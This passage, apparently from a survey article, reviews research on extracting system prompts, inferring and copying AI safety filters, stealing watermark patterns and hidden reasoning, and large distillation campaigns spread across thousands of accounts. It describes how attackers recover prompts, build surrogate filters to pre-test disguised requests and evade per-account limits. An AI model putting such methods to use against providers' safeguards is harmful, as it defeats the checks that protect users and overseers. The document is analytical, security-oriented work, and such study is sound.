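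Li and colleagues also measured whether a recovered prompt helps an attacker make the chatbot follow planted instructions. The success rate rose from 13% without a recovered prompt to 77% with one from ExtraHerO. However, the researchers worded the attack differently in the two cases. Even output2prompt's reconstructions, which contained almost none of the key terms, raised the rate to 41%, so the new wording may account for much of the increase.

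### How well defences work

The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with prompts they had written themselves. They also tested a much longer warning that listed the known extraction techniques. These are the average similarities between the recovered and original prompts:

| Defence | Similarity | Reduction |
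|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | |
| Short instruction | 0.676 | 6.0% |
| Long warning | 0.587 | 18.4% |

The short instruction made the result slightly worse for Claude Opus 4.5, raising similarity from 0.600 to 0.616. Even with the long warning, no model's similarity fell below 0.5. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current technology can't keep system prompts secret.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers built the test prompts from the identities and guidelines that JustAsk had collected in the earlier experiment. A model could therefore score well by describing itself as it had before, without revealing anything from the test prompt. To find out how much of the 0.587 is leakage, the researchers would need the score of a model with no prompt, which they don't report.

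Li and colleagues' results suggest that a short instruction can work better as a defence than you would expect from the 6.0%. Adding one cut the share of key terms that ExtraHerO recovered from 49.9% to 14.6%, a relative drop of 71%, but cut the similarity score only from 81.4% to 72.6%, a relative drop of 11%. Anyone looking only at similarity would have concluded that the defence hardly worked. Li and colleagues caution that none of the attacks they tested was designed to get around a defence, so a more determined attacker might recover more.

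An instruction not to reveal the system prompt can't stop extraction methods that don't involve asking for it. Output2prompt recovered only 1.1% of the key terms without the instruction and 1.8% with it, so this weakness hardly mattered here.

A stronger defence, ProxyPrompt, replaces the prompt's text with a list of numbers optimised to produce the same behaviour, which leaves no readable wording to repeat. Finding those numbers requires access to the model's weights, so a provider could offer this defence, but a business that uses the model through an API can't set it up alone. Zheng and colleagues left it out of their tests for that reason.

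### What captured prompts contain

Volunteers have collected hundreds of supposed system prompts in public repositories. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merges four of these collections into a set of 407 files from 62 companies. Anthropic published 31 of the prompts, and the rest are unverified leaks or reconstructions.

People often read leaked prompts as statements of a company's values, but most of the text describes how to use tools. A simple program sorted each paragraph by its main purpose:

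| Purpose | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and procedures | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity | 2.9% |
| Legal matters | 2.1% |
| Guarding against planted instructions | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

In an automated check of 48 paragraphs, the program sorted 35 correctly (73%). The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the gap between tools and safety is large enough that a fair number of errors would not eliminate it.

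The most forceful rules follow the same pattern. Patsakis and colleagues found 4,725 lines with words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL". Of these, 639 were about using tools, 478 about handling files and code safely, and 56 about harmful content. A short rule can still matter a lot, so word counts don't measure how important safety is to a company.

Many prompts also contain instructions that may conflict. For example, 286 files ask for both brevity and thoroughness, although these requests may apply to different situations. Some files contain text from other companies' prompts. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt from Tencent's coding assistant also appear in the prompt of Cline, an open-source tool.

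In a sample of 95 prompts that covered all 62 companies, 35 companies used at least one defence against manipulation, and most of these relied only on instructions to keep the prompt secret. Patsakis and colleagues warn against treating such instructions as effective protection, because most of the prompts in the collection were leaked.

### Published prompts as a check

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 (Willison, 2024), so leaks can be compared with an official text, which is rarely possible. Patsakis and colleagues found five models with both a leaked and an official prompt. They split each official prompt into overlapping five-word sequences and counted how many appear word for word in the leak.

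| Model | Words in official prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Official text found in leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

The first four leaks contain most of the official text. This supports their authenticity but doesn't prove it, because anyone could copy a published prompt and add invented material. Comparing the texts can't verify the roughly 17,000 additional words in an average leak, most of which describe tools.

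The low figure for Sonnet 4.6 doesn't prove that the leak is false either. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and a genuine leak could come from one of those.

Safety policy makes up about 35% of the official prompts and 9% of the leaked ones. The leaked prompts still contain more safety text, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,100, because they are much longer. The percentage is lower because the leaked prompts add tool descriptions, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic publishes safety rules it doesn't use.

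Leaks are a poor record of how prompts change over time. Between consecutive official versions of the Claude Sonnet prompt, Anthropic added or removed about 1,300 words on average. In one collection of leaked Claude prompts, the average change was about 15,000 words. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable leaks, which may capture different parts of a prompt each time.

xAI also publishes Grok's prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that the company put them on the code-sharing site GitHub after an incident in May 2025 and promised regular updates. In November 2025, the institute found no such disclosure by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their leading models.

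A published prompt may not be the one in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic replies from Grok partly on a line in its system prompt that told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand at the time.

Publishing a system prompt can also make later recoveries harder to interpret. When a user seemed to have obtained the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. A match with a public text is therefore convincing only if the model couldn't have got the text from the web or its training data.

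Anthropic and xAI can't be relying on the secrecy of the prompts they publish, either for safety or to keep ahead of competitors, but they may still rely on the secrecy of what they don't publish. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, regrets that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The official Claude prompts also omit the tool descriptions that make up most of the leaked versions.

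### Designing for disclosure

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, advises developers to assume that their system prompts will become known. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns against treating a system prompt as a secret or relying on it for security. Users can work out many of a prompt's restrictions from the application's responses, even if they never see the exact wording.

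OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who learns about the limit may try to get the model to ignore it. Hiding the prompt would not fix the weakness, which is that the bank relies on the model to enforce the limit. Ordinary software should check each transaction regardless of the model's output.

OWASP tells developers to keep passwords and access keys out of the system prompt. It also recommends checking the model's output with a separate system, because a model trained not to reveal its prompt may still reveal it. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP advises using several agents and giving each only the permissions it needs.

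OWASP released a new edition of its list of risks on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP renamed this entry "hidden context exposure". Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that it covers any text that users aren't meant to see but an attacker can get the model to repeat. Besides the system prompt, a model can repeat any internal documents or notes from earlier conversations that an application places in its context.

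## Safety filters: what their decisions reveal

A separate filter, like the one OWASP recommends for checking a model's output, reveals some information each time it blocks something. An outsider may learn that the filter exists, whether it checks the user's input or the model's answer, which topics it covers, which product it is, and where the boundary lies between allowed and blocked requests. A filter's existence and topics are fairly easy to find out, and some providers announce them. The boundary is much harder to recover. The best-known attempt to copy this boundary from commercial systems reported a high success rate, but that rate did not measure blocking decisions.

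### Each answer is a labelled example

Each time a service blocks or allows a request, the user gets an example labeled with the filter's decision. With enough examples, someone can train a surrogate model that predicts the filter's decisions on new requests.

A filter's yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, and less if the decision is predictable. Requests near the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it allows reveal the most. If a filter blocks 1% of ordinary requests, each one reveals about 0.08 bits on average.

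The theory behind this predates chatbots. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who sends test messages to an account to see which ones the spam filter blocks. The spammer wants to get a message through with as few changes as possible, which doesn't require understanding the whole filter.

Their main results are for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 2, "free" has 1, "meeting" has −2, and the threshold is 1.5. A message with "free" and "prize" scores 3, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1, and the message gets through. Since only that word changed, anyone who sees both decisions can conclude that "meeting" has a negative weight.

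Lowd and Meek prove that if the features can take any numerical value, the spammer can find every weight to any chosen precision, apart from a common factor. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The common factor stays unknown because doubling all the weights and the threshold changes no decision, much as an unknown matrix G leaves a language model's logits unchanged.

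If each feature is instead the presence or absence of a word, finding out whether a given word can ever change the decision is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight changes the decision only when the other words bring the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination can be as hard as choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Although this can make the filter hard to reconstruct, the spammer can still efficiently find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one, provided that every change counts equally.

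Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words to add or remove, the median number of queries was about 10,000 for one filter and 25,000 for the other. With 23,000 words, the medians were 119,000 and 261,000. The disguises never used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the simulated spammer never found a first word that changed the decision.

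The theorems assume that the spammer knows which features the filter uses and that the filter gives consistent answers. Lowd and Meek left open what happens if the filter is noisy or its owner retrains it often. They also describe a filter that allows only two messages. Someone who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Many current safety filters are language models themselves, with no short list of known features to weigh, so the theorems don't apply to them.

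### A refusal can come from the filter or the model

When a chatbot declines a request, a block by a safety filter and a refusal by the model itself can look almost the same to the user.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured what share of refusals came from a safety filter rather than the model behind it. They put WildGuard, an open-source text filter, in front of two open-weight models. Because they ran the system themselves and knew the fixed sentence that the filter returned, they could count the refusals from each source exactly. Of 100 disguised harmful requests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the filter produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. When they gave the filter the undisguised requests, which a real filter would not receive, its share rose to 99%. When the requests arrived as images, which WildGuard can't read,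 its share was zero.

In another comparison, a model refused 100 of 100 requests with an image-reading filter and 91 with a text-only filter. The image-reading filter produced 99 of the first set of refusals, while the text-only filter produced none of the second. An outsider who counted only refusals would have concluded that the two filters were about equally strict.

Auditors who don't run the system have to infer whether a refusal came from the model or from an external filter. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) divides refusals into errors, canned messages and model-generated refusals, and assumes that the first two come from an external filter. Some services identify the source in the error message. For example, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records an error from Microsoft's Azure service stating that the prompt had triggered the content management policy.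 The study counts this as a refusal but labels it as coming from the provider.

A refusal may also have nothing to do with the topic. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in its first round of data collection were about the length of the text. A surrogate that learns only "allowed" and "blocked" would miss answers that come with warnings. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), six models refused less than 0.1% of the time and mostly showed caution by adding warnings.

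### Detecting a filter and its topics

In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) developed a way to tell from outside whether a system has a filter. They compare a service's replies to harmless prompts with its replies to prompts likely to set off a filter but not the model's own refusals. A filter may change the status code, add a field to the reply, return the same sentence each time or answer unusually fast because the model never started writing.

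Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary of the study it ran with Lancaster University, reports tests on 162 systems that combined nine filters, six ways of reporting a block and three models. With 40 prompts per system, the method reportedly detected every filter and raised no false alarms on unfiltered controls. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than the 162 detections, because the study used only three models and so may have had few controls.

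Simpler approaches did worse. Status codes and similar technical signals alone revealed 67% of the filters. A language model that read the replies detected 86%, but it also reported a filter in 33% of the unfiltered controls. Timing helped but could mislead, because a model without a filter sometimes gives shorter, and therefore faster, answers to malicious prompts.

After learning what a block looked like on each system, the method could also distinguish blocks from the model's own refusals on 100 new prompts. Its average F1 score, which reflects both missed blocks and false alarms, was 98%. The topics it recovered largely matched the vendors' descriptions: jailbreaks, toxic content, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the model to follow. These topics are too broad to show exactly what a filter allows, such as which insults get through.

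### Identifying the product

Many developers use a ready-made filter instead of building one. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which filter a chatbot uses. Every filter makes characteristic mistakes, so they looked for texts that one filter wrongly flags as unsafe and others let through. If a chatbot refuses those texts about as often as the filter flags them, it probably uses that filter or a closely related one.

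They tested for four open-source filters, WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard. For each of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, they built one chatbot without a filter and ten with different filters. The method gave the right answer in every case, whether the filter checked the input or the output. It was also right for all 36 combinations of input and output filters tried on Llama 3.1.

Some margins were narrow. A chatbot with LlamaGuard 3 on its output scored 0.44 in the test for LlamaGuard 2, just below the 0.5 cut-off for a match. The method also recognised two filters from the Aegis series, which Nvidia's researchers built by training LlamaGuard further. It therefore identifies a family of filters more reliably than an exact version.

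Yang and colleagues did not test rule-based filters, and they describe identifying a fully proprietary filter as a harder problem. Their perfect score is therefore not evidence that outsiders can identify the filters OpenAI or Anthropic build for their own models. The same test could help owners find out whether someone is using their filter without permission.

### A surrogate for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3

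Yao, Xia and colleagues reported in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (November 2025) that they had copied the safety filters of three commercial systems, with a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 and API costs below $85.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, as their surrogate. They had one collection of jailbreaks, with 3,600 prompts for training and 400 for testing, and one of prompt injections, with 4,200 for training and 800 for testing. In the more successful version, the surrogate answered prompts, the commercial system graded its answers, and training favoured answers with high grades. The researchers then concentrated on the prompts where the surrogate differed most from the commercial system.

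The surrogate learned to be safer than surrogates trained with two older extraction methods, but it usually remained less safe than the originals. These are toxicity scores for the answers, as judged by LlamaGuard, where lower is safer:

| System | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, surrogate | Injections, original | Injections, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
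| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the ChatGPT surrogate scores eight times as high as ChatGPT. The result depends partly on the judge. When GPT-4o graded the answers to injection prompts, all three surrogates scored slightly better than the originals. The paper's finding that the surrogate fully matched ChatGPT after 600 rounds of training is also based on GPT-4o's grades, and grades from two other judges showed less progress.

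### What the surrogate copied

Yao and colleagues measured the rule matching rate of 0.92 with a multiple-choice test of values covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics, so it does not show how often the surrogate blocked the same requests as the original. Two chat models may agree on such questions because their developers trained them towards similar values, even if neither learned from the other. The Llama model's score before the extraction training would show how much of the agreement came from the extraction.

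The paper also reports that the surrogates classified prompts as malicious or harmless with 84% to 90% accuracy. The correct answers seem to have come from the datasets rather than the commercial systems, even though the task sounds closer to a filter's job. The published figures for all three systems fit a jailbreak test of exactly 200 malicious and 200 harmless prompts. If the systems' own decisions had been used as the correct answers, the number of blocked prompts would probably have differed between systems.

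After training on jailbreaks, the surrogates for the three systems were also almost equally good at separating malicious injections from harmless prompts. They scored between 0.959 and 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They may have learned a general idea of what a malicious prompt looks like instead of three different sets of rules.

It is also doubtful that Yao and colleagues copied a separate filter. Their definition of a guardrail includes one built into the model, and they trained their surrogate on grades that the chat system wrote. Those grades depend on the language model as well as on any filter. In the experiment by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, two systems refused almost equally often, although only one of their filters had blocked anything. Surrogates trained on those refusals would look similar and reveal little about either filter.

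The study is evidence that an outsider can cheaply train a small model to imitate some of a commercial system's caution, but it doesn't establish that the outsider has recovered a filter's rules.

Even a direct measure of agreement would show little about borderline cases if most test prompts were clear-cut. Suppose a test has 900 obvious prompts and 100 borderline ones. A surrogate that matches the original filter on every obvious prompt and guesses at random on the rest would agree with it about 95% of the time. A test on ordinary traffic would be even easier to pass. If the filter blocks 1% of requests, a surrogate that never blocks anything agrees with it 99% of the time.

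A copy's errors can also run mostly in one direction. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) compared a medical model with a copy trained on its answers. The two received the same safety verdict on 40 of 50 adversarial prompts. On most of the other ten, the original refused and the copy answered unsafely. To judge a copied filter, we would need to know how often it agrees with the original on borderline prompts, with wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked requests counted separately. We would also need to know how often the original gives the same decision on repeats of the same prompt.

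### What providers tell users when a filter fires

Much of what these studies infer is public for some services. Anthropic tells customers in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* that its classifiers check inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that they sometimes block legitimate requests.

Anthropic has also begun to say more about individual refusals. In 2025, Anthropic told developers that a blocked reply would contain the stop reason "refusal" and no further message. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed five categories that can accompany a refusal:

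| Category | What the request could involve | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or ways to exploit software flaws | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Reproducing the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

Some refusals have no category. Anthropic intends the charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards, and applies them only in categories where it has measured few false positives. The lack of charges for cybersecurity and general harms therefore suggests that those two classifiers block legitimate requests more often than the other three.

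The timing of a refusal gives another clue. If it arrives partway through an answer, the classifier acted after the model had begun to write. A refusal before any output is consistent with a check on the input, but the model may have written something that the service held back.

Developers can also ask the API to pass a blocked request to another Claude model. The customer then gets an ordinary answer, along with a record of which model declined, which one answered and the category of the refusal, if there is one. Someone who counts only visible refusals would miss these blocks. For about an hour, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, so the first model's classifiers don't check them.

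Customers of this API can largely tell from the labels whether a classifier or the model refused, which outsiders would otherwise have to infer. The labels don't show how close a request was to the classifier's threshold. Some other services give an indication of this. OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, returns scores as well as flags.

Yao and colleagues suggest that providers watch for suspicious query patterns, withhold or blur responses to risky queries, and keep changing the filter's rules. They don't test any of these defences. Blurring responses would make it harder for developers to understand why a service has blocked a legitimate request.

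## Which safety mechanisms depend on secrecy

A provider that makes its filter's responses less informative is trying to hide the filter's rules. How much protection this gives depends on what happens when outsiders learn the rules anyway. Since the 19th century, a standard principle in cryptography has been that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

### Secret designs and replaceable keys

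In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages armies needed to protect, and an army in the field could easily lose a codebook to the enemy. His second rule was that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. This became known as Kerckhoffs's principle: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

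An encryption key is a short piece of information, such as a number, that the users choose and can replace. The design is everything else, including the method, the machines and the manuals. If a spy copies the key, the users can protect future messages by picking a new one. When security depends on a secret design, a leak forces them to invent, test and distribute a new system. Most civilian encryption therefore combines published algorithms with secret keys.

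The principle allows secrecy as an extra layer of protection. Governments often keep military ciphers secret, perhaps including some that would be secure even if published.

The principle is harder to apply to AI. Cryptographers expect that nobody can work out a good cipher's key in practice, even from a huge number of encrypted messages. AI safeguards offer no comparable assurance. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

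Many safeguards also have no equivalent of a key that can be replaced once it leaks. A company can retrain a filter that blocks requests about nerve agents, but the new version has to block the same kinds of request as the old one. An attacker who has learned roughly which requests the old filter blocked may therefore still know roughly which ones the new filter will block.

To judge how much a safety mechanism depends on secrecy, we can ask what exactly is secret, whether the model's ordinary answers reveal information about it, whether the operator can easily change it, and what protection remains once outsiders know it.

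| Mechanism | What is secret | Do answers carry information about it? | Cheap to change? | What remains once outsiders know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules in a system prompt | The wording | Yes | Yes | The model's training and any checks outside the model |
| Filter boundary | Exactly which requests the filter blocks | Yes, a little with each decision | Partly | Blocks on clear-cut requests |
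| Abuse-detection thresholds | How much suspicious activity triggers action | Very little, until a block or ban | Yes, within limits | A cap on what each account can do unnoticed |
| Watermark key | Which words the watermark favours | Yes, in every watermarked answer | For new text only | Very little |
| Hidden reasoning | The model's intermediate text | Partly | The encryption, but not a leaked text | The model's refusals and filters on its answers |
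| Limits per account | Often nothing | Yes, through error messages | Yes | The same limit, multiplied by the number of accounts |
| Architecture | The model's size and layout | Yes, especially if the API returns logprobs | No | Almost everything |

### Rules, boundaries and thresholds

Changing a safety rule in a system prompt only takes a text edit, but it does little to restore secrecy. The model has to read the new text too, and researchers have recovered the substance of some prompts whose originals they could check. It matters more whether the rule needs to be secret. A rule that makes an exception for anyone who types a staff code word fails as soon as the code word gets out, while an instruction to refuse questions about weapons can work just as well when users know about it.

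Anthropic has published the general design of its filters, such as the use of synthetic data to train its classifiers, but not the finished classifiers. This is like publishing an algorithm and keeping the key secret, except that the company can't freely move the secret part, which is the boundary between what the classifiers allow and what they block.

Someone who has a good copy of a filter can test disguised requests on it in private and send only the most promising ones to the real service. The provider then sees fewer blocked requests and loses some of its warning. Yao and colleagues call this "reconnaissance" and distinguish it from stealing the filter as intellectual property. Their study didn't establish that their copies were good enough for this. Even if an attacker had a perfect copy, the original filter would still stop careless attackers and anyone whose request is too blatant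 to disguise.

Abuse-detection systems track how an account behaves over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists signs such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and highly repetitive prompts, but not the thresholds at which the company acts. An ordinary answer shows only that the account hasn't triggered a block. A ban reveals more, but the attacker loses the account, so only someone with many accounts can learn from repeated bans.

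Of these mechanisms, thresholds come closest to a replaceable key, because the operator can change them overnight. However, the operator can only choose values above the usage levels of legitimate customers. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, but this still limits how much each account can do.

### Watermark keys

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text to recognise it later. In a widely studied design known as KGW, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text.

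Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each step. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

A text with 130 green tokens is 4.2 standard deviations above the average. This would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 tries, so the provider can be fairly confident that its model wrote the text.

This design seems to follow Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method is public and the operator can replace the key. Unlike a good cipher, though, it leaks information about its key. A watermark has to change the text measurably to be detectable, so every watermarked answer carries information about which tokens the key favours, and a large collection of answers carries a lot.

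*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker can approximately reconstruct a watermark's pattern from API answers, without the key. The attacker can then add the watermark to text the model never wrote (spoofing) or remove it from the model's own text (scrubbing). For under $50, the paper's automated method could do both to the leading schemes of the time, with an average success rate of over 80%. Other researchers had already suspected that spoofing was possible, but nobody had noticed how much a stolen pattern would help with scrubbing.

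*DITTO* (2025), a study of spoofing, describes a growing trend of attacks that first steal a watermark's pattern and then use it. It cites a 2024 method that recovers the green tokens without access to the provider's detector, and a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) that learns an approximation of the model's probabilities and then removes the watermark. *DITTO* uses distillation to forge a model's watermark. These studies show that published schemes can fail against someone who only sends queries, but they don't measure how well any particular company's live watermark would resist these attacks.

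Replacing a watermark's key helps less than replacing a cipher's. The new key protects only new text, while text already copied or published still has the old pattern. The detector must keep trying every past key, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If a single key wrongly flags one human text in 100,000, a detector that tries 100 keys can wrongly flag up to one in 1,000. Someone who has learned an old pattern can also keep forging text that matches the old key.

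Watermarking loses more of its value than most safety mechanisms when outsiders learn its secret. Once they know the pattern, a test for it no longer proves that the model wrote a text or suggests that it didn't.

### Hidden reasoning

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) recovered hidden reasoning from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This was possible because customers could reuse encrypted reasoning blocks across sessions and models.

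The researchers had no original text to compare with the recovered reasoning, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens that each API reported for 120 programming problems. The two matched closely for most problems. This is good evidence that they recovered most of the reasoning, but it can't confirm every word. They told the providers about the attacks before publishing, and by August 2026 the same attacks no longer worked.

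According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company fixed this by having the API check that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that originally came before it. On four models, including Claude Fable 5.2, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it. Anthropic documents this check publicly, and knowing about it isn't enough to get past it, so in that respect it meets Kerckhoffs's requirement for a design.

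The check also affects honest developers, whose software can now cause an error if it rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it. Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning and may produce many more output tokens, which they pay for. Anthropic first applied the check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and applies it to every account on Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

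Better encryption can't completely hide a model's reasoning. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so someone may be able to get it to repeat that reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning blocks can only be "semi-hidden" unless the model resists every such attempt.

Visible answers also carry some information about a model's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which another team reconstructed GPT-5.4 mini's approximate reasoning from its answers and summaries. A small model trained on these reconstructions scored 76.0% on a math test, compared with 68.4% for one trained on answers alone.

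The encryption also hid private information from the people it belonged to. Developers had posted session logs online that contained encrypted blocks they couldn't read. In 315,320 blocks from public logs, Panfilov and colleagues found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which they deleted after counting. Some of the personal information described invented people in test scenarios. In real users' sessions, about 9% of the private items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so users could not have found them by rereading it before sharing the log.

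### Why limits per account fail

Most extraction methods combine many answers, each of which reveals little. Suppose someone needs N answers and the provider allows L answers per account. The accounts then cost

C = (N / L) · a

where a is the cost of creating one account. Making the limit ten times as strict makes C ten times as high, but it doesn't make the extraction impossible as long as the accounts look unrelated. If a method needs 5,000 answers, for example, a limit of 1,000 per account stops a person with one account and barely slows down a person with five.

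A limit on each prompt has a similar weakness, because people can vary their prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which looks harmless on its own. It recognised an attempt to copy a skill only because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

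### Copying campaigns reported in 2026

Attempts to copy models by distillation provide the best public evidence of how widely someone can spread queries. These campaigns collect answers to use as training data rather than to measure the model's internals, but they raise the same problem for anyone trying to limit what a customer can learn.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Much of this traffic went through proxy services that resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek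 employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The numbers reported in September were much higher. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, nearly four times the number of queries used in the largest hidden-dimension extraction that OpenAI confirmed. The report attributes another 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days.

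The number of accounts shows why individual limits had little chance. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the figures for Alibaba's busiest day, and Anthropic gives the others:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
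| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The averages hold for each account only if the accounts shared the work equally and did nothing else. An ordinary customer might easily send six requests a day, so a limit strict enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would also have stopped many legitimate users.

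According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training. Real people's requests are varied, so they are hard to catch with a detector that looks for repetitive prompts. SenseTime bought some of its material from data vendors who had collected other people's conversations with Claude, so no limit on SenseTime's own accounts could have prevented this collection.

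Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The US government makes the same general accusation. In a joint advisory on distillation from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies also accuse them of spreading the work over several providers so that no single one would see all of it.

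### The privacy cost of pooling records

A provider can find such a campaign only by comparing accounts. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. For the campaigns it reported in February, it compared IP addresses, payment methods and other request metadata, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The American agencies also want companies to combine information from model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

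Carlini and colleagues warned in 2024 that pooling customers' records would create a significant privacy risk. To find variations of one prompt across hundreds of accounts, a provider has to keep a searchable record of everyone's prompts for some time, which can attract hackers and legal demands. The provider also has to link accounts that their owners may have kept separate for good reasons. It will link some people by mistake, since students or colleagues can share an internet connection. If companies exchange the data, more organisations can lose or misuse it.

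Anthropic's September report shows how sensitive such records can be. The requests that Moonshot forwarded included footage of one person from surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Those from DeepSeek included working credentials for a Russian government database, and those from Xiaomi contained the names and contact details of customers who wrote in at least a dozen languages. The users had chosen another company's model and probably didn't know that Anthropic would receive their data. The companies that forwarded the requests exposed that data first, but Anthropic's investigation into copying then exposed it to another group of people.

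A provider could reduce the risk by storing coded fingerprints of prompts instead of the text, or by comparing only metadata. Fingerprints work well for finding exact repeats but can miss reworded prompts. Metadata can still identify people, as the tracing of DeepSeek's researchers shows.

Another option is to make accounts harder to create, which increases *a* in the formula above. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans those who don't. This makes a large network of accounts more expensive, but it also prevents some customers from using the service anonymously.

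### What secrecy can achieve

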